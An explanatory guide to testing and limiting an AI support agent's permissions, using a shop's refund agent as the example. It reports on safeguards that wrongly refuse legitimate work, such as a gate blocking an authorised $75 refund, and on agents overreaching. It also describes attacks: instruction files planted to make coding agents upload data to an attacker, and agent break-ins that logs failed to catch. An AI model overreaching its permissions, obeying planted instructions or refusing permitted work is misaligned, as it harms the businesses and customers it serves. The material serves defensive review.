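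Auto mode came close to that figure, but it also refused very little legitimate work. On the same 316 legitimate calls, it refused 1.3% to 2.5%, while the others refused 5.4% to 32.3%. Its scores are less certain because the researchers had to instruct Claude Code's agent, which did not always comply, to propose each call. They put these instructions in the system prompt. When they put them in the user's message instead, auto mode allowed every call, as if the user had requested it.

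AgentDojo's standard attack failed against the researchers' agent even without a safeguard, so its failure with a safeguard in place would not by itself have shown that the safeguard worked.

The ranking of the first four safeguards is uncertain because their confidence intervals overlap. The five safeguards that rely on a model can also decide differently on identical inputs. They repeated 91% to 98% of their decisions, and AC4A's leakage ranged from 9.6% to 13.6% over three runs. AgentDojo's checks confirmed only 27% of the labels identifying which calls were excessive. The rest depend on *Ajar*'s rules, and some borderline calls could reasonably be labeled either way.

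The shop could write a small test of this kind by hand. The test would replay the step that reads order 4417, then check whether the gate would allow a £38 refund, a £95 refund, a refund on order 9021 and an email to a stranger. It would show that the policy for ticket 881 allows the £95 refund.

### The same refund with and without permission

A gate may refuse a $75 refund because the employee's authority to make refunds has ended, or because it refuses every $75 refund. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (Jing, Chen and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes these cases by keeping the action fixed and changing only the evidence that someone authorised it.

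The AuthorizationPairs benchmark has 50 written scenarios with four versions each. The policy permits the action in two versions and forbids it in the other two, for example because a manager has withdrawn a delegation. A gate that always gives the same answer is therefore right half the time. Three security experts labelled the 200 versions independently and agreed unanimously on 186. Whenever a gate allowed an action, the researchers carried it out in a test environment and checked the resulting balances, records and files.

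Two of the eight tested gates were right on all 160 versions in the test set. Qwen3Guard, a model built to screen for harmful content, allowed 72 of the 80 forbidden actions. A refund request contains nothing offensive, so a content filter is unlikely to stop it.

The researchers also found gates that looked safe because they were broken. One used a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, prompted to give a decision with detailed reasons. It let through none of the 80 forbidden actions, but only 10 of the 80 permitted ones. The model rejected 22 of the forbidden actions, and the software blocked the other 58 because it could not read the model's replies.

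Forcing the model to answer in a valid format fixed this. The gate still stopped every forbidden action and now allowed 71 permitted ones, compared with 60 for a simpler gate that asked for only a decision. Despite the higher total, the repaired gate refused two requests that the simpler one had allowed. One was a $75 refund that an employee could make under an active delegation of up to $100.

A second set of 1,215 requests came from public examples of formal access policies, and the software that enforces those policies supplied the correct answers. Qwen3.5-27B wrongly approved one request and wrongly refused ten. A second reviewer, GPT-OSS Safeguard, caught the wrong approval but blocked 171 requests that Qwen had correctly allowed. Safeguard had made no mistakes on the written scenarios, so companies should test a reviewer on their own policies before relying on a published score.

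Jing and colleagues propose three conditions for accepting a change to a gate. The changed gate must refuse a chosen set of forbidden actions, return a readable decision every time, and keep allowing a fixed list of permitted requests. If it stops allowing any request on the list, the change fails, even if the gate succeeds on new requests. The shop's list might include a refund for a customer whose husband placed the order, if the shop's policy permits it. These tests cover single decisions, so the shop would still need to test whole tickets.

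### Taking a permission away

The shop can also remove a permission and see whether the agent still finishes the job. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Aletheia*, automated this for the instruction files that coding agents read in a project. An attacker could add a line to such a file telling the agent to upload an archive before it finishes. Aletheia, their system, checks the file in four steps:

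1. A model translates the file's requests into separate permissions. The upload needs permission to read the archive, run a transfer program and connect to the attacker's server.
2. The agent does a coding task in a sandbox with all of these permissions, and ordinary software tests check the result.
3. Aletheia restores the project, removes one permission and runs the task again. The agent still reads the instruction to upload, but the sandbox blocks part of it.
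4. If both results pass the tests, Aletheia reports the permission as unnecessary for this task. It then repeats the third step for each of the others.

Removing a permission doesn't always remove access. If the agent may read a whole folder, deleting its separate permission to read one file in that folder changes nothing. Let $\mathcal{A}(C)$ be the operations allowed by the full settings and $\mathcal{A}(C^{-p})$ those allowed without permission $p$. The result counts only if

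$$\mathcal{A}(C^{-p}) \subsetneq \mathcal{A}(C),$$

meaning that the restricted settings allow strictly less.

Aletheia flagged all 314 malicious files in the evaluation and 3 of the 85 harmless ones. Checking a harmless file took 44 seconds and cost $0.22 on average. These results come from one model and one small task, renaming a function. That task needs almost no extra access, which made the attacks easier to catch. Other tasks, such as publishing a release, may require permissions that renaming a function does not.

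For the support agent, the shop could remove the mailbox search and replay a sample of closed tickets. If the agent resolves them all, the permission can probably be removed. If it fails on some, the shop should rerun those tickets with the permission restored, because the model may have failed for another reason. The shop should also test removals together. The agent can get an email address from either the order or the account profile, so it may pass when either source is removed but fail when both are.

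### Measures for a review

A review of the support agent needs at least six measures:

- **Unused permissions:** the permitted operations that none of the tested jobs needed.
- **Overreach blocked:** the share of unauthorised calls that the safeguards stopped.
- **Legitimate actions refused:** the share of authorised calls that the safeguards stopped.
- **Tasks completed:** the share of jobs with the right result and no overreach.
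- **Delay:** how many jobs had to wait, and for how long.
- **User effort:** the number of prompts and the time people spent answering them.

Live logs are a poor way to measure how much of the agent's overreach is blocked, because an unauthorised refund that got through may look like any other refund. The shop has to insert test calls that it knows are unauthorised. It also has to check for unused permissions over a long enough period, since an operation that nobody needed in spring may be essential for the January stock count.

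Suppose the shop replays 200 closed refund tickets, which together need 600 legitimate calls, and separately tests the safeguards with 50 unauthorised calls. It tests the original service account, the policy used for ticket 881, and the same policy with an added rule that a manager decides any refund above the item's price. The figures in this example are invented.

| Measure | Original account | Ticket policy | Ticket policy and manager |
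|---|---|---|---|
| Unused permissions | 9 of 12 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Overreach blocked | 0 of 50 | 44 of 50 | 48 of 50 |
| Legitimate actions refused | 0 of 600 | 12 of 600 | 13 of 600 |
| Tasks completed | 190 of 200 | 181 of 200 | 180 of 200 |
| Delay | None | None | 14 tickets, 40 minutes each |
| Staff time on the 200 tickets | None | None | 28 minutes |

The ticket policy stops most of the overreach, but nine more tickets fail. If those customers' partners had placed the orders, the shop could let a clerk link a second order to a ticket. It would then have to rerun the 50 unauthorised calls, because the new feature might also let the agent reach order 9021.

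The manager stops four more unauthorised refunds and refuses one legitimate one. Whether that is worth 28 minutes depends on how much money is involved and how often the agent proposes such refunds in real use, which planted calls cannot measure. The delay averages 2.8 minutes over all 200 tickets, but 14 customers waited 40 minutes each.

The shop could also let one planted refund go through to the dummy account and see whether anyone notices it in the logs. Zack Korman, who runs the AI security firm Embroidery, argues in ITPro's *After recent hacks, enterprises need to gain control of their own AI* that this is the real test of monitoring. He says OpenAI had logs of its agents' recent break-ins but didn't catch them.

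### When to review again

These results apply only to the product the shop tested. Some changes should lead to a new review even if everything seems to be working.

| Change | What to check again |
|---|---|
| A new model | Every permitted operation, including those the old model couldn't carry out |
| A new or updated tool | Added operations and arguments, and new routes to blocked operations |
| A new data source | Whether outsiders can write to it, and what private data it contains |
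| A new group of users | Whose permissions the agent uses, and who can read its replies |
| A new program or person acting on its output | What the output now sets in motion |

For changes that arrive with a software release, the shop can compare permissions automatically. Let $P_{\text{old}}$ and $P_{\text{new}}$ be the operations permitted before and after the release. The additions are $P_{\text{new}} \setminus P_{\text{old}}$ and the removals are $P_{\text{old}} \setminus P_{\text{new}}$. A useful report would also cover limits on arguments, data sources and the programs that read the agent's output:

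```
RELEASE 12 compared with RELEASE 11
  added     merge_accounts
  widened   issue_refund: may now pay a different card
  removed   search_mailbox
  changed   model version
  new       finance program reads "suggested refund"
```

The comparison must list individual operations, because a setting such as "everything in the order connector" doesn't show when new ones are added. A named person should approve each new or widened permission before the release goes live. Removals are less of a security risk, but they can break legitimate work, so the shop should replay its list of permitted requests to check that they still work.

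A release report can still miss the finance program, which isn't part of the agent's software. An expiry date on the permission gives the shop another chance to find the program. The permission's owner should get a warning a week or two before that date, and the permission should stop working if no one renews it by then. Short-lived tokens don't serve this purpose, because a harness can obtain a new one-minute token for every refund for years without anyone reconsidering whether the agent should make refunds.

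### Who is responsible for what

The model developer controls training and knows how the model behaved in its own tests. It can publish those results with the harness and settings it used, and warn customers before changing which model a product name refers to. It can't test a finance program it doesn't know about. If it also supplies the harness, it is responsible for the default settings too.

The product company chooses the tools, credentials and gates, so it has to test them together. Often two companies share this role, as when a software supplier builds a staff application and a shop connects it to its own payment system. The supplier knows when a connector gains an operation, and the shop knows who acts on the agent's output. Their contract should specify who runs the review after an update, or each may assume the other has done it.

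Users are responsible for what they ask for and what they knowingly approve. A clerk can reasonably be held responsible for approving a £95 refund if the screen showed the amount and the kettle's price, but not for an order number that the prompt left out or a token she didn't know existed.

Evgeny Zaretskov, group chief security officer at the technology company SOFTSWISS, told ITPro that a company remains accountable when it uses an agent, because it selected the agent, connected it and decided what it was allowed to do. But how a court would divide any loss the agent causes depends on the contract and the country.

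### Advice and binding duties

Most of the guidance on agent permissions is voluntary. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software security risks, covers the subject in OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency*. It defines excessive agency as a weakness that lets unexpected, ambiguous or manipulated model output cause damaging actions, whatever made the model go wrong. It gives three root causes, all of which the shop's original design had:

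| Root cause | Example in the shop |
|---|---|
| Excessive functionality | The agent has a tool for replacing the tax table |
| Excessive permissions | Its account can open every customer's orders |
| Excessive autonomy | It can pay a large refund without anyone checking |

OWASP recommends first reducing the number of tools an agent has, then reducing what each tool can do. An agent that doesn't need to fetch web pages, for instance, shouldn't have a tool for fetching them. In the 2026 edition of OWASP's list of LLM risks, excessive agency rose from sixth place to third, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. The magazine attributes the rise to practitioners' view that the threat has grown.

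The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is at an earlier stage, with a draft project set out in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026). In the paper, NIST asks companies and public bodies how they should identify, authenticate and control agents that act with little supervision (Biometric Update, *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents*). The project would test approaches with commercially available technology and produce a practical guide (Hogan Lovells, *Shaping the future of AI security*).

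NIST published the draft on 5 February 2026, and it drew more than 600 formal responses. Ryan Galluzzo, who helped write it, is due to present the next steps on 10 November, according to the conference listing for *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). The draft creates no legal duties, and a company can't yet claim to meet a NIST standard based on it.

The EU AI Act's human-oversight rules cover only systems that it classes as high-risk. Article 14 requires providers, which develop such a system or sell it under their own name, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. Those people must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of the tendency to trust it too readily, override its output and stop it. Article 26 requires organisations that use the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

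These duties don't apply yet. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026 moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act, such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law.

Refunding kettles isn't on the Act's list, so these duties probably wouldn't apply to the support agent. They probably would apply if the shop used the same assistant to rank job applicants. Article 14 doesn't require a person to approve every action, and a company that relied on approvals alone might struggle to show that its oversight was effective.
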